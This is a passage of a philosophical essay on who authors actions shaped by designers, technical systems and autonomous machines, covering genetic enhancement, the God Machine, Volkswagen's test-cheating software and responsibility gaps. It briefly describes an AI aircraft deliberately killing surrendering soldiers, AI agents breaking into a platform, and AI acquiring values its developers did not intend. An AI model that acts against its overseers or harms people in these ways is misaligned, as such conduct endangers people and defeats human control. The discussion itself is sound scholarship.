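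Parents also push children into music with lessons, praise and threats, but Habermas argued that upbringing differs from genetic design because it works through communication. Parents address even a small child, and their demands rest on reasons that she can later examine and reject. As an adult, she can break with their ambitions, and psychoanalysis may resolve even a neurosis that they caused. She cannot argue with a genetic programme, which Habermas called "a mute and, in a sense, unanswerable fact".

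He added that adults who deal with one another as equals could in principle change places, but a designed person can never design her designer. Children depend on their parents too, but this dependence fades as they grow up. Ordinary parents also do something irreversible when they bring a child into existence, but in doing so they don't choose what she will be like.

Habermas admitted his doubts. People got used to what Copernicus and Darwin told them about their place in the universe, and he wondered why they should not say "so what?" to this news too.

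### Was there anyone to rob?

One objection to speaking of a genetic programme is that genes are not programs. Parents might have an embryo altered for athletic ability and find that their son prefers accountancy. Herissone-Kelly (2012), in *Habermas, Human Agency, and Human Genetic Enhancement*, pointed out that an enhancement affects only some traits and could not fix a whole life history. Other critics, whom Wienmeister (2022) discusses in *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas*, add that the interaction of genes and surroundings always leaves a child's development partly open. These points refute the idea that parents could write a life in advance, but Habermas had already said that he did not rely on it. He was troubled by how the child would see herself once she knew of the intervention, however little it had achieved.

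Herissone-Kelly reports that even Sandel saw a difficulty in the argument, since nobody chooses her own genes anyway. Parents who choose their daughter's genes settle what would otherwise have been left to chance, so they rob her of nothing. There was no earlier, unmodified girl whose plans they overrode. This is a good reply to the charge that parents rob their child, but Habermas can answer that her parents, unlike chance, want something from her.

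The bioethicist John Harris, who favours enhancement, compared genetic design with ordinary parenting. Parents choose a child's food, schooling and values long before she can object, and he argued that if influence on that scale destroyed autonomy, nobody would ever have been autonomous. The contrast Habermas draws between genes and upbringing, which is meant to block this objection, is less sharp than he made it. Parents choose their child's first language without consulting her, and she will never find out how she would have thought in another. She can no more argue with the effects of malnutrition in infancy than with a gene. And a woman who resents the musical ear her parents selected for her can still ask them to justify their choice, and can decide not to play music.

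Defenders of enhancement can add that a new ability gives a child more to choose from. A girl with perfect pitch may still become a plumber, but a tone-deaf girl has little hope of becoming a violinist. This argument works best for general advantages such as a stronger immune system, which Habermas himself thought compatible with the aims of medicine. It works less well for traits that help with some pursuits and rule out others. For example, parents who arrange for a son to be seven feet tall improve his chances in basketball but make it impossible for him to become a jockey.

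Wienmeister thinks that many of Habermas's critics misread him. They treat his argument as a prediction about what gene editing would do to people, but on her reading he was asking what kind of people we want to be, and whether we want parents to have this choice at all. Once parents have it, even a child whom nobody altered can regard her genes as the result of a decision to leave them alone. On this reading, Habermas does not have to rely on genetic determinism. But Wienmeister acknowledges that if the biology hardly matters, it is difficult to say why editing differs from education, and that Habermas has no conclusive argument against a community that comes to accept enhancement as part of a good life. The unaltered child is also a problem for him, because if a decision not to intervene divides authorship too, nobody born after the technology arrives is the sole author of their own life,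 and designed people are no worse off than the rest.

A stronger defence of Habermas rests on the relation between designer and designed. He wrote that his concern was whether programming would rule out symmetry between them, and the answer doesn't depend on how much genes can do. Parents who choose their daughter's genes to make her a musician treat her partly as a product, whatever she goes on to do. This is a serious objection to how they treated her, but it gives weaker support to the claim that they co-author her life, because one person can have a permanently unequal relation to another and still play no part in what the other does on a given day.

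Herissone-Kelly shares the unease about enhancement, but he drew a useful distinction between responsibility for a trait's *origin* and responsibility for its *presence*. The parents are responsible for the origin of their daughter's musical ear, but she can still take responsibility for its presence, as people do for a quick temper that they inherited and have to manage. Oddly, he was more suspicious of abilities that adults choose for themselves. He felt that if he altered his own genes so that he could run a four-minute mile, the run would hardly be his, because the ability would not have grown out of the self that chose it. His argument for this rests mainly on intuition, and people who have had laser eye surgery don't seem to feel that way about their improved sight.

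The legal doctrine of intervening acts also favours the daughter, since twenty years of her own decisions lie between her parents' choice and her first concert. But those decisions have to be informed. Habermas feared what would happen when a child found out that her parents had designed her. A daughter who never finds out may be in a worse position, because she can't decide whether to go along with a plan she doesn't know about.

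### The God Machine

Parents who choose their child's genes leave the later decisions to the child. The philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson imagined a device that intervenes in the decisions themselves. Their God Machine is a computer that monitors people's thoughts and, when someone is about to commit murder or a similarly grave wrong, changes the intention before the person can act on it. The person notices nothing and believes he changed his own mind. The machine does not intervene when people choose well or commit only minor wrongs.

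The thought experiment was a response to Harris's *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), which opposed drugs and other techniques aimed directly at moral feelings and recommended education, upbringing and better thinking in general. Harris took a phrase from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God makes human beings able to stand "though free to fall", and argued that there is no virtue in doing what one cannot help doing.

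Savulescu and Persson thought that the freedom to fall would be a small loss. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, quotes a passage in which they argue that the law already forbids serious crime, so the machine only makes impossible what people were never free to do. They add that if this is a loss, the absence of victims outweighs it. The comparison with law is poor, because a law against murder gives a man a reason not to kill but leaves him to decide whether to obey it. Even a locked door, which does stop him, leaves him wanting to get through, whereas the God Machine changes what he wants.

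Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, insisted that the machine would leave people with extensive freedom, which is true of the great majority who never plan an atrocity. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, asked whether something can count as moral enhancement if it denies people the possibility of choosing to try to be good. Most people under the machine could still try, but Harris's worry fits the would-be murderer better, because the machine acts before he can change his own mind.

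The five tests of authorship give very different results for these two kinds of people. Suppose one man considers killing his business partner and decides against it, while another decides to do it and lowers his gun only because the machine intervenes. The first man caused his own restraint, intended it, felt it as his own and can explain it. He also controlled it, because his judgement guided his hand, although the machine would have overruled him had he decided to kill. In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used a similar case, in which the intervener never has to act, to argue that people can be responsible for what they could not have avoided.

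The second man causes what happens only in the sense that his arm lowers the gun. He intends to lower it, but the machine gave him that intention. He had judged that he should shoot, so he had no control. Yet he feels that he relented, and he may be proud of it for the rest of his life. He deserves no praise for sparing his partner, and anyone who learned the truth could fairly ask him why he had decided to kill. The question of why the gun went down is for those who designed the machine and those who keep it running. Authorship of this one act has moved away from the man, and he cannot tell that from his own feelings.

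Critics have looked for a firmer basis for the freedom to fall. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, suggested that an Aristotelian version of Harris's objection might survive the God Machine, but that its defenders would still have to explain why this freedom is worth more than good behaviour. *Better living through chemistry* instead draws on Philip Pettit's idea that freedom means having no master, even a kind one, and concludes that the machine could make people unfree although it interferes only with immoral choices. That seems right about freedom, but it doesn't show that people lose authorship of their actions, since a man who decides against murder while living under such a master still makes that decision himself.

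### Are the makers of AI the new Conditioners?

Nobody has the control over human minds that these writers imagined, but in *On the Abolition of Man* (2024) the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether the people who build AI systems are acquiring something like it. Researchers in AI alignment try to give such systems goals that humans can accept, and they treat values as natural things that engineers can shape. An AI has no natural upbringing to fall back on, so somebody has to shape its values, and companies already write rules for how their models should behave. If such systems come to steer much of what happens, a few people in one generation could fix the values that guide the future. Carlsmith thought the resemblance to Lewis's dominant age was real. Even if everyone now alive took part in the decision, they would be a tiny group compared with all the people who might live later.

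Carlsmith denies that such influence must be tyranny. In his example, a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who cares only about making paperclips. You can divert it to a button that will create Bob, who loves joy and beauty and will be glad to exist. Carlsmith argues that this is very different from breaking into Alice's house at night and altering her brain. Suppose also that Bob will receive a machine that can make either paperclips or joy, and that you choose to create him because you know which he will make. Carlsmith thinks Lewis would have to call Bob a slave. But Bob can think about the choice for as long as he likes, nobody threatens him, and he makes joy because he loves it more. Carlsmith concludes that you and Bob both chose freely, and that what Bob does is still his own action even though you created him.

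The example depends on compatibilism, the view that an act can be free even if earlier causes fully explain it. Carlsmith supports this view by asking you to imagine learning that some powerful being created you because your goals suited its own. You could still quit your job or join the circus, since your brain and your circumstances have not changed. On this view, a creator's freedom does not reduce Bob's.

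This is a good answer to Lewis's claim that pre-ordained people are weaker for it, but it does not absolve the creator. Suppose you wanted a well poisoned, and chose Bob because you foresaw that he would poison it thirty years later. Philosophers who reject compatibilism would say that Bob was only your instrument. A compatibilist can hold Bob fully responsible and you responsible too, as the law does with an assassin and his client. You are a co-author of the poisoning because you foresaw that particular deed and meant it to happen. Parents who choose a gene for musical ability foresee no particular concert. They may be co-authors of their daughter's talent, but not of what she plays. Lewis's Conditioners, with their perfect psychology, would come much closer to co-authoring particular actions.

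Carlsmith also rejected Lewis's last step. People who gain the power to rewrite their values still have values while they decide how to use it. Because they love kindness and don't want a cruel world, they can refuse to make their descendants love cruelty. Lewis would object that they are using their love of kindness to judge itself. But if that disqualified them, a father who didn't believe in an objective moral law would also be a tyrant for teaching his son to share. A toddler has few settled values for his father to consult, so the father has to shape some of the child's values himself.

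Bob's case fits current AI imperfectly, because developers train a system by adjusting its internal connections over and over rather than creating a finished mind at the press of a button. Carlsmith warned that the system may acquire values during training that conflict with the ones its developers want. Further training would then look more like altering Alice's brain. Carlsmith did not think such alteration is always wrong. He would allow the use of a dart that made a Nazi permanently kind if that were the only way to stop him from killing five children. The dart would do to one man roughly what the God Machine would do to any murderer. Carlsmith would not allow it against a law-abiding neighbour who stacks boxes of paperclips in her garden. Whether training could wrong an AI system in this way depends on whether the system matters morally, which he left open. For authorship, how late and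 how often the developers step in matters more. If they keep adjusting a system in response to what it does, they are more like the company that resets the batter's chip between pitches than like Bob's creator.

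## Can a large technical system act without anyone being its author?

Someone could find and question the designers in the cases so far: the inventor of the batter's chip, the parents who pick a gene, even Lewis's Conditioners. Much of what technology does to people has no such designer. Millions of households need a car to buy groceries because of many decisions by planners, shopkeepers, carmakers and drivers, but nobody decided that they should. Some writers have concluded that large technical systems follow a course of their own, and that the people inside them carry it out without being its authors.

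### Ellul and the one best way

Ellul made the boldest version of this claim in *The Technological Society*, which appeared in French in 1954. He used "technique" to mean any method that people adopt for its efficiency, including propaganda, police work and office organisation as well as machines. He thought that once experts have measured the alternatives and found one superior, nobody has anything left to choose. When a previously impossible operation becomes possible, surgeons perform it. Someone who can only pick the most efficient method isn't choosing, since a machine could make the same selection. Ellul called the human being "a device for recording effects and results obtained by various techniques" in an extract reprinted in No Tech Magazine's *Characteristics of Modern Technique (1)* (2010).

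Ellul also thought that technique grows by itself, because each solution creates problems that only more technique can solve. Waste-disposal units in kitchen sinks make housework easier but pollute the rivers, so engineers have to find a way to put oxygen back into the water. He thought individual inventors matter less and less. In 1939 researchers in Germany, Norway, the Soviet Union, the United States and France had all reached almost the same point in atomic research, and he took such coincidences as a sign that anyone sufficiently up to date could make the next discovery.

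On his account, technicians are not in charge either, whereas Lewis left a few hundred people in control. Each technician understands only a fragment, and "the internal laws of technique" coordinate the fragments. Even if the technicians underwent a moral conversion, nothing would change, because they would just stop being good technicians.

*Confronting the Technological Society* (Matlack, 2014) reports that the Jesuit scholar Walter Ong, at a conference that discussed Ellul's argument, agreed with much of it but complained that "he makes technology a Frankenstein's monster". The main objection to Ellul is similarly that he mistook human decisions and interests for necessity. Some of his own examples support this objection. He reported that companies bought patents for new machines in order not to use them, and that in 1933 buyers acquired and destroyed the machines of England's largest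 glass factory. Ellul expected technique to crush capitalism because of such behavior, but the owners had plainly rejected the more efficient method because it suited them to do so. He also held that building the bomb was a necessary stage of atomic research, while conceding that states would not have spent so much on it without a war to win.

Before anyone can find the "one best way" to do something, somebody has to decide what to count. A method is efficient only relative to a purpose and a list of drawbacks. The best way to make glass, for example, depends on whether you count fuel, wages, breakages or burned hands. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg's *Critical Theory of Technology* holds that technology has democratic possibilities that remain suppressed today, which requires that more than one path be open. Elsewhere, Feenberg gives the example of nineteenth-century mill machinery, which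 manufacturers built at a height to suit child workers. Mill owners treated child labour as a technical necessity until the law restricted it, and then manufacturers built machines for adults.

Ellul's argument about competition is stronger. A firm that refuses the cheaper method may go bankrupt, and a country that refuses the better weapon may lose a war. But people under such pressure still act themselves, as Aristotle's captain did when he threw his cargo into the sea.

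### Winner on ends that follow means

The American political theorist Langdon Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, accepted much of Ellul's account but denied that "the car literally drives itself". People want, think and decide at every step, he said, but they don't relate to a large system as they do to a tool. A person using a tool has an end in mind, picks a means, uses it and judges the result. Hardly anyone goes through all these stages with a power grid or an airline. Most people come in at the last stage, as consumers, and have no say in the design or the goals.

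Winner's main idea was reverse adaptation, which he defined as "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". For example, the wish to get about becomes the wish to own a car. Teachers of speed reading reduce reading, which can have many purposes, to words per minute. Organisations do something similar when they outlive their purpose. After putting men on the moon, NASA needed a new reason to exist and proposed a space shuttle, new aircraft and trips to Mars. Power companies advertised appliances that used a lot of electricity while warning the public of an energy crisis.

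Winner often wrote that "the system" seeks a mission or creates a need, though he admitted how easily people talk about objects as if they were alive. If we name the managers in these sentences, most of his examples describe people protecting their budgets. He could answer that replacing the managers would make little difference, since their successors would face the same incentives. That may be true, and it is a good reason to reform the organisation, but the managers still authored their actions, even if others would have done the same in their place.

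Winner's most dramatic case is the German mobilisation of 1 August 1914. The plan had been in preparation since 1892, and a single army corps, one of forty, needed 6,010 railway cars. Hours after giving the order, Kaiser Wilhelm heard that Britain might keep France neutral, and he told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to stop the advance in the west. Moltke replied that it could not be done. Winner took this as an example of a system that its commander could start but not stop. But he also reported that the historian Barbara Tuchman had found evidence that the plan could have been halted, and the head of the army's railway division later published a book explaining how he would have done it. So Moltke stopped the Kaiser by giving him an answer that was probably wrong. Even if Moltke had been right, the Kaiser would still have been the author of the order, as Aristotle's stone-thrower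 is the author of his throw.

Winner thought that large organisations also give people excuses, and wrote that in such a system "the very notion of a 'deed' seems to evaporate". Adolf Eichmann, who organised the trains that took Jews to the death camps, told a court in 1961 that he was a small cog. After the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, Lieutenant William Calley's lawyers argued that he was a cipher in the army's machine, while his superiors pleaded that they had been too far away to know. Those close to the killing and those far from it could both use their place in the system to claim innocence.

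The courts disagreed and convicted both men. Winner himself described officials who arrange not to hear about misdeeds so that they can later truthfully deny knowing about them. Ignorance may excuse an act, but someone who takes steps to remain ignorant is at least responsible for that ignorance.

### Guns, speed bumps and scripts

Ellul and Winner both asked whether people or technology were in control. The French sociologist Bruno Latour thought this was the wrong division. He rejected both the slogan of gun opponents, that guns kill people, and the American gun lobby's reply that people kill people. He argued that when a man picks up a gun, both the man and the gun change. Someone who only wanted to hurt his enemy may find, once he is armed, that he wants to kill him. For Latour, the actor is therefore a new one, the person with the gun.

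Latour extended this to ordinary devices. *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors* (Brey, 2014) explains that he thought a police officer and a speed bump can carry the same "program of action", that cars in this street should go slowly. For Latour, when a flashing light gets a driver to fasten his seat belt, the driver, the car, its engineers and the police produce the act together, and crediting it to one of them only shifts our attention.

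Latour's colleague Madeleine Akrich described how designers put such programs into things. In 1992 she compared a device to a film script, because its designers imagine who will use it, with what skills and motives, and build those expectations into it. One of her cases was a solar lighting kit that French engineers designed for poorer countries. They gave it non-standard plugs and fixed lengths of wire so that users could not tamper with it, and a regulator that cut the current to protect the battery. Users complained about sudden darkness, and an electrician departed from the designers' script by fitting a circuit that bypassed the regulator.

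The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek argued that devices shape choices by changing what people perceive and what they can do about it. An ultrasound scan shows an unborn child as a possible patient. It also gives the parents a decision to make, since even declining a test is now a decision. Unlike Latour, Verbeek did not treat people and things as equals, but he thought the parents' choice could not be understood without the scanner.

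Brey agreed with all of them that artefacts affect how people behave and how things turn out, but he disagreed with calling artefacts agents. He thought a concept is useful if it brings out important features of a situation without hiding others, and that the concept of agency hides too much when applied to artefacts. A moral agent can reason about right and wrong, is expected to behave decently, and can fairly be praised or blamed. A speed bump meets none of these conditions. The officer can wave an ambulance through, or explain why she didn't, whereas the bump jolts the ambulance like any other vehicle. Brey therefore called artefacts "moral factors", meaning parts of an arrangement that make a moral difference to it.

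Defenders of artefact agency concede much of this when they discuss blame. Brey describes a theory by Powers and Johnson on which a speed bump is an agent but a pothole is not, because someone meant the bump to slow cars down. Yet Powers and Johnson hold the people who gave the bump that purpose, chiefly its designers, morally responsible for what it does. By the five tests, artefacts do much to cause and shape what happens, but people are still answerable for it. The gun may well explain why an angry man killed his enemy when he would otherwise have bruised him, but the killing is still his act, and he may also have to answer for carrying the gun.

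### Too many authors to find

If people are answerable for what a large technical system does, hundreds of them may be. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say, even in principle, who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson proposed asking what each official contributed, what they knew and whether they acted under compulsion. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that punishes people for things they could not have known about, and blaming everyone equally, because that ignores the differences between them.

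The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to software in 1996. According to *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which revisits her argument for machine learning, she also named three other barriers to accountability: developers treat bugs as unavoidable, people blame the computer as if it were a moral actor, and companies own software without being liable for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* adds that inquiries into computer-related disasters usually lead in many directions, because these seldom come from a single mistake.

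"Many hands" can mean that the responsible people exist but are hard to find, or that nobody did enough to be responsible. Records, whistleblowers and subpoenas help in the first case. The second is a real threat to authorship. Christian List and Philip Pettit proposed a way to meet it in *Group Agency* (2011), arguing that an organised group can itself be an agent, with judgements that are not simply those of its members.

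Suppose three managers agree to launch a car only if its brakes are safe and its price is right. Anna thinks both conditions hold. Ben trusts the brakes but not the price, and Carla trusts the price but not the brakes. One majority therefore considers the brakes safe, and another considers the price right. If the company follows the majority on each condition, it will launch the car, even though two of the three managers, Ben and Carla, can truthfully say they opposed it. List and Pettit proved that no voting rule that meets a few modest conditions can always avoid such conflicts if it bases the group's view on each question only on members' views on that question. To be consistent, a group must sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject.

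They argued that such a group can be responsible if it faces a significant choice, can understand the reasons for and against, and controls what happens. Control is the difficult condition, because only people can press buttons or sign letters. They compared the group's control to the effect of temperature in a sealed flask of boiling water that cracks. One molecule breaks the glass, but the water's temperature made it nearly certain that some molecule would. Similarly, a company's policies can ensure that someone carries out an act, whoever that person turns out to be.

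Pettit uses the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* to show what goes wrong when we don't treat groups as agents. The ferry capsized in 1987, killing 193 people, after leaving port with its bow doors open. An official inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the company's prosecution for manslaughter collapsed because English law then required a senior individual to be personally guilty. If we treat the company as an agent, we can hold it to account without inventing a guilty individual.

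According to List and Pettit, people can't escape responsibility by blaming the company, because members remain responsible for what they personally did and for how they set the group up. Anna, Ben and Carla chose their voting procedure, and any of them could have objected when they saw where it led. A group must also be organised to count as an agent. Hobbes's requirement of a representative excludes a mere crowd, and so does List and Pettit's requirement of consistent judgement. The latter might also exclude the AI agents that together broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, depending on how well they were coordinated.

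### Who cheated at Volkswagen?

Volkswagen's diesel scandal is a good test of these ideas because prosecutors and courts have spent years establishing who did what. In 2006 the company was developing a diesel engine for the United States, where limits on nitrogen oxides were about to tighten. According to the statement of facts that Volkswagen accepted when it pleaded guilty in 2017, supervisors realised that they could not design an engine that met the limits and attracted enough buyers, so they had engineers develop software to recognise an official test. Some of the engineers objected and raised the matter with their superiors. At a meeting in about November 2006, a manager told them to carry on and, in effect, not to get caught.

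Several companies worked on the code. Bosch supplied the engine control unit and its basic software, and the engineering contractor IAV helped Volkswagen develop the part that detected a test. Regulators test cars on rollers, where the steering wheel hardly moves, and follow a fixed pattern of speeds. The software compared signs such as steering angle, speed, air pressure and running time with those of a test, and the emission controls worked fully only when they matched. On the road, the car could emit up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

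In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University reported that Volkswagen diesel cars had high emissions on the road. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year, using the excuse of bugs that Nissenbaum had described. In September 2015 it admitted that it had used software to cheat on emissions tests. The head of its American business then told Congress that a couple of software engineers were responsible.

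Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies and paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion. An American court sentenced James Liang, an engineer who had worked on the software, to 40 months in prison, and Oliver Schmidt, a manager who had misled regulators, to seven years. IAV also pleaded guilty. In 2025 a German court convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud and gave two of them prison terms. Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive until 2015, denied wrongdoing, and a court suspended his trial because of his health.

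Ellul's account fits the Volkswagen case badly. The engineers faced a technical problem they could not solve, but only because managers also insisted on cost and sales targets. Volkswagen could have fitted a more expensive exhaust system or sold fewer diesels. Winner's reverse adaptation fits better. Regulators wanted clean air and judged it by emissions on a test bench, and the engineers made the test result their goal. But the engineers hid what they were doing, so they must have known that passing the test did not mean the air was clean.

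The software was a structural cause of the pollution, in Dretske's sense. The owners also caused it whenever they drove, but they did not know what their cars were doing, so they did not pollute to that extent voluntarily. The supervisors and engineers did know, and they intended the software to do exactly what it did, so the pollution had authors even though many people contributed to it.

Group agency helps explain this case because the deception lasted nine years while people changed jobs, and later engineers refined a scheme that others had started. The flask comparison explains how a policy can outlast the people who made it. But the company's guilt added to that of its employees without replacing it. The ferry case is closer to a deed with no individual author.

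### A theorem about groups of humans and AI agents

*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) sets out to show mathematically that such cases must arise once AI agents become autonomous enough. Tibebu and Shemtaga consider a group of humans and AI agents who influence one another, and ask how to divide responsibility for each type of outcome. Let ρᵢ(o) be agent *i*'s share of responsibility for outcome *o*, CEᵢ(o) the causal effect of *i*'s action (how much it changes the probability of *o*), and κᵢ(o) the probability that *i* could assign to *o*, given what *i* does and knows at the time. They require any fair division to meet four conditions.

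| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Only agents who affected the outcome bear responsibility for it | If ρᵢ(o) > 0, then CEᵢ(o) > 0 |
| Foreseeability Bound | No agent's share exceeds the probability with which that agent could foresee the outcome | ρᵢ(o) ≤ κᵢ(o) |
| Non-Vacuity | At least one agent bears more than a trivial share | ρᵢ(o) ≥ τ for some *i*, with τ > 0 |
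| Completeness | The shares add up to the whole | Σᵢ ρᵢ(o) = 1 |

The theorem concerns groups that contain a feedback loop between humans and machines. In the hospital example, a diagnostic program's output goes to a program that recommends treatments, a physician reviews the recommendations, and her updates go back to the diagnostic program. Some outcomes depend only on the agents in the loop, so by Attributability nobody outside the loop can bear responsibility for them.

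Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an AI agent's autonomy by multiplying the fraction of its behaviour that its supervisor would not approve by the fraction of its beliefs that the supervisor cannot know. Λ is the lowest such product in the loop. Their key lemma is that nobody in the loop can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ. If the smallest loop has *n* members, their shares of responsibility can therefore add up to at most n(1 − Λ), but Completeness requires them to add up to 1. This is impossible when Λ exceeds 1 − 1/n, a threshold called the "accountability horizon". With three members, the threshold is about 0.67. If Λ is 0.7, each member can bear at most 0.3 of the responsibility, so at least a tenth of it belongs to nobody. The proof does not use Non-Vacuity.

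None of their three worked examples crosses the threshold. In the hospital Λ is only 0.175. A group of trading programs comes close, at 0.621, and crosses only when they increase its autonomy. The third example, AI systems that assist elected officials, contains no loop, so the theorem does not apply at any level of autonomy. All 3,000 artificial groups they generated behaved as the theorem predicts, but this tests only the mathematics, not how real organisations behave. More transparency would help by making the AI agents' beliefs easier to know, but the model counts this as lowering the agents' autonomy.

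A critic should reject the Foreseeability Bound. If a man loads one chamber of a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder and fires at a stranger, killing him, he could foresee the death with a probability of one in six. Under the axiom, he therefore bears at most a sixth of the responsibility. Nobody else affected the outcome, so the other five sixths belong to nobody, even though no AI was involved. Courts do consider whether a person could foresee a danger, but they don't reduce his guilt in proportion to the odds. The lemma has a related weakness, since an outcome can be hard to predict and still likely. Someone who has no advance information about how a coin will land can still give heads a probability of one half.

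Completeness is also doubtful because it assumes that responsibility is a fixed quantity to share out, which Douglas's example of the shop robbers gave us reason to question. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite joint and several liability in support of Completeness, but under that rule each defendant can owe the full amount, so the shares can add up to more than 100%. They accept that the impossibility might disappear if groups as well as individuals could bear responsibility, as List and Pettit think groups can.

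Their divisions also assign shares of responsibility to the AI agents. In the hospital loop, which they count as safely below the horizon, the physician is the only human, and the Foreseeability Bound limits her share to 82.5 percent. The rest falls to the two programs. If a program cannot be held responsible for anything, there is already a responsibility gap at a level of autonomy far below the one in the theorem.

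## When a machine acts on its own, is anyone the author?

In the hospital example, a physician read the programs' recommendations before anything happened to a patient. Many machines now act without anyone reviewing their decisions first. Philosophers have argued for more than twenty years about who is responsible for what these machines do, but less often about whose action it is. Their central term is *responsibility gap*, meaning a harm that no human can fairly be held responsible for.

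### Machines that learn on the job

The term comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts with ordinary devices. A manufacturer transfers control of a device to the user by explaining in an operating manual what the device will do. Even a candle has a sort of unwritten manual. You are responsible if you burn down your house while using a candle normally, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

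Machines that learn upset this arrangement. Matthias described a tower block where software learns by trial and error where to send the lifts. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor it should leave idle lifts waiting there, and afterwards it has to change its behaviour again. Learning by trial and error involves errors, so no programmer can remove them all in advance. Suppose an executive waits half an hour for a lift and misses a meeting, at great cost to her company. The manufacturer can say that the software had changed its own settings since it was installed, and that nobody could have predicted this particular wait. Matthias's argument runs roughly as follows:

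1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. A learning machine changes the rules it follows while it is operating, in response to surroundings that its makers cannot foresee.
3. Neither its makers nor its operators can therefore predict or control what it does on a particular occasion.
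4. Often nobody can supervise it either, because it works too fast or has information that a supervisor lacks.
5. So it would be unfair to hold any human responsible for some of the harm it does.

Matthias thought society would not give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work. He also concluded that we must attribute their errors to the machines themselves and not to their designers or operators.

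The argument depends on looking at one occasion at a time. The manufacturer could not predict this wait, but it knew that some people would have long waits. Matthias dismissed statistics on lift performance because they do not guarantee that a lift will work. That is true, but people are often responsible for harms that were only likely. In a footnote he allowed that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. He called this a different point, and much of the later debate is about whether it is.

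His own first example also shows that a loss can have no culprit without anything being morally wrong. A NASA technician steers a vehicle on Mars with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. The vehicle falls into a hole in a sandstorm. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the cost, as it does with other accidents. A gap is therefore troubling only if somebody ought to answer for the harm.

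### Three suspects for a war crime

Sparrow (2007) describes such a case in *Killer Robots*. An aircraft controlled by an AI system deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The system acts for reasons, not because it mistook its target or misunderstood its orders. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or wanted revenge for other robots that the enemy destroyed. A human pilot who did this would be charged with war crimes.

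Sparrow considered three candidates for responsibility and ruled out each. The programmers built a system that makes its own decisions, so they could not fully predict or control what it would do. The commanding officer sent the aircraft out, but his orders did not determine what it would do there. The machine made the decision, but punishing it would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow also held that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. Otherwise, he argued, we treat our enemies like vermin, and their families never learn who killed them or why. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

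Sparrow's argument relies on an idea of autonomy close to Aristotle's idea of an origin. An autonomous agent's actions begin in that agent and reflect its own ends, and Sparrow inferred that nobody else can be responsible for them. This does not follow, because an assassin's shot begins with the assassin and serves his own ends, yet the client who hired him is guilty too.

The machine in the example is also hard to imagine consistently. If it can resent the loss of its comrades, it seems to have the kind of mind that could be held responsible for a crime. If it has no such mind, it looks more like a complicated missile, and Sparrow accepted that missiles with a limited ability to find their own targets raise no new problem of this kind. The gap in responsibility exists only if some machines fall between these two cases. Sparrow thought advanced machines probably would, because they would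 be independent enough to excuse the humans but not enough to take the blame.

Sparrow's point about the families is more convincing. The officer can explain why he sent the aircraft, but not why it bombed men who were surrendering. Even if a court convicted him, the families would not learn that reason from his testimony.

### Whose intentions does a computer carry?

The philosopher Deborah Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), denied that machines ever act alone. She began with a standard account of action, in which an agent's beliefs, desires and intention to act must cause a bodily movement, and that movement must affect someone who can be helped or harmed. Computers arguably meet every condition except the one about mental states, because they never form an intention to act. To show why intention matters, Johnson imagined two men, John and Jack, with the same beliefs and desires about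 a woman called Mary. Both have a gun within reach, but only John shoots. The difference is that John formed an intention to shoot, and Johnson located his freedom in forming that intention.

Johnson thought computers carry the intentions of the people who design and use them. A designer prepares a device to respond to certain inputs in certain ways, and a user puts it to work. For example, soldiers bury a landmine, and years later a child steps on it and dies. Neither the soldiers nor the designers intended to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded. Johnson applied the same reasoning to a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them and learns better methods as it goes. Its designer and user may no longer know exactly how it works, but she thought that only meant they had taken a risk.

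The landmine is a good example because no one else makes an informed choice between the burying and the explosion, so nothing breaks the chain of causation in the legal sense used earlier. Johnson was less convincing when she said that computers can never be moral agents. She admitted that human freedom is mysterious and that we can't know whether the unpredictability of some computers resembles it, which means we can't rule out that it does. She also said that designer, device and user act as one, but this hides differences between them, such as that the soldier chose the field and the designer may never have heard of the country.

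Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, accepted that machines can be agents in a minimal sense, in that they act by themselves according to a goal or norm. But she argued that their goals come from people. In her example, an app monitors a patient's mental health and errs on the side of caution when the risk of self-harm is unclear. The software picks out the warning signs, but its designers decided on this caution, and a doctor may have decided that it suited this patient. The app may form smaller goals, but these serve the goal that people gave it.

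This is a good reason to question the designers and the doctor, but a weaker reason to say that the machine cannot be responsible. Soldiers and employees also pursue goals that others set, and we still hold them responsible for how they do it.

### Four grades of agency

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, gave a better account of the difference between the app and the employee. He asked what sort of agents machines are rather than whether they are agents, and distinguished four grades of agency.

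| Grade of agency | What it takes | Example | Does an automated car have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Pursuing a goal in response to one's surroundings | A robot that looks for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket | Yes |
| Principled | Pursuing a goal while keeping to rules | A player who tries to score within the rules of the game | Yes, it follows traffic rules |
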